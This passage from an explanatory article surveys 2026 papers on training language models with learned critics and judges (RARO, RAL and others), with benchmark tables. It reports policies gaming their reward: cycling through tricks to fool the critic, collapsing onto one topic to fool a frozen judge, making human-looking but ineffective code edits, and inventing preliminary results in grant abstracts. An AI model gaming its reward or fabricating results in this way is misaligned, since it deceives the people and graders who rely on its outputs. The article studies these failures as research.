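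Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers; on DeepMath, a broad collection of maths problems; and on poetry. They scored the poetry by how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the published one.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry wins, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
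| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO nearly matched training with the answer checker on Countdown but fell almost 9 points short of it on DeepMath. The poetry result is the most relevant to tasks where no checker exists, but it depends on the judgments of one language model.

Two features keep the critic from relying on superficial differences. The critic must reason before choosing, and half of its training examples come from a store of the policy's past answers. Without the store, the policy cycled through tricks, returning to each one once the critic no longer detected it. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output a tie every time. On a 1.5B model, removing the store lowered DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, and removing the critic's reasoning lowered it to 35.9%.

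The critic remains useful after training, and keeping it requires no second model because the critic and policy are the same network with different instructions. Cai and colleagues had the critic judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the policy, which raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### A judge that needs only reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses a simpler design called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). A separate language model, the *judge*, receives a question and a single answer, without the reasoning. It outputs the probability D that the answer came from the reference set rather than the policy. D is the policy's only reward, and the policy receives it only if it follows the required format.

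The reward is D itself instead of AIRL's formula because D always lies between 0 and 1. AIRL's formula gives 6.9 when D is 0.999 and grows without limit as D approaches 1. Such extreme values can make training unstable.

This can teach a model to be correct, as in multiplication, where the reference answer is always the right product. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the best possible judge gives a reward of 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.56, for the right product and 0 for any other number. The answers have no style to compare, so the judge can distinguish reference answers from the policy's only by checking the arithmetic. Even when the policy is right 99% of the time, the best possible judge gives rewards of 0.50 and 0.

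Bou and colleagues tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a version of Countdown that requires writing code, and on working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The Countdown scores, in the middle column, include partial credit for well-formed but wrong programs.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown in code | Chemical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
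| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

With a large enough judge, RAL did about as well as training with the answer checker on the first two tasks and better on the third. However, RAL was trained for more steps, and its judge on the Countdown task had 32 billion parameters while the policy had 1.7 billion. Fine-tuning did best by a wide margin on the chemistry task. It failed at multiplication, which is less surprising given that the fine-tuned model had to state the product immediately, without working it out.

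RAL guards against style shortcuts by continuing to train a capable judge. Once the policy copies a superficial feature of the references, the judge can no longer use that feature to tell the two apart and has to learn another difference. Larger judges gave rewards that tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely. On Countdown, the smaller judges stopped improving the policy or made it worse.

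A judge that does not train can fail badly. Bou and colleagues asked a policy to write abstracts of research papers and rewarded it whenever a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook the result for a real biomedical abstract. The reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With RAL, almost all the abstracts were biomedical and their subjects remained varied. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training the judge, because RAL also used a different model as the judge and a graded reward instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Comparing RAL with a frozen copy of its own judge would have been a cleaner test.

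The hardest task was to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant application from its title alone. People with biomedical training saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time with the RAL-trained model, 44% with the same model before RAL training, and 21% to 37% with three leading commercial models.

The imitation is impressive, but an abstract that looks real is not necessarily a good one. Real applicants describe preliminary results, so the policy, which had only a title to work from, learned to make them up. One of its abstracts reports that a new treatment worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. The judge cannot penalise such inventions if they resemble what real applicants write.

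### Limiting what the classifier can use

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model on human corrections to faulty programs, using a discriminator that started as a copy of the same model. With the discriminator as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer, but its corrections worked no more often. The size of an edit is much easier to judge than whether the program works. RAL's weaker results with small judges suggest that a larger discriminator might have done better.

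Damani and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only programs that passed their tests, using the discriminator's output as the size of the reward. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. They also recommend controlling what the discriminator receives. For stories, they gave it a compressed description instead of the full text, which removes many clues about wording and layout.

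*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits the classifier to eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. Anyone can inspect the weights and see, for instance, whether the reward favours long answers, but the limit does not prevent the classifier from learning such a shortcut.

Their classifier was better at telling expert answers from model answers than at picking out a model's best answer. It scored a random expert answer above a random model answer 83% of the time for adult readers and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 answers from one model, its choice beat a random alternative only 54% and 63% of the time, respectively, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar. A feature shared by all of a model's answers can't help rank them, even if it helps identify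 the model.

The same features were more useful as a training reward. A fine-tuned model's answers beat those of the original model 79.0% of the time. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%, while further training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%, so the demonstrations contained information about how to combine the features.

### Training a new model on the finished reward

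Reranking is an easier test of a reward than training a new policy on it. In reranking, the reward only has to choose among answers that a model already gives, whereas training searches for whatever scores highest, including bad answers that the reward overrates. Gleave and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the finished reward in the maze, but the papers on R-AIRL, RARO and RAL do not report doing this.

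RAL's judge is only a tool for training, and Bou and colleagues say users can discard it afterwards. R-AIRL's classifier and RARO's critic are better candidates for training a new policy, since both have proved useful for choosing answers. But Cai and colleagues warn that RARO's critic may favour very different answers at different stages of training, so the new policy's behaviour could depend on when the critic's training stopped.
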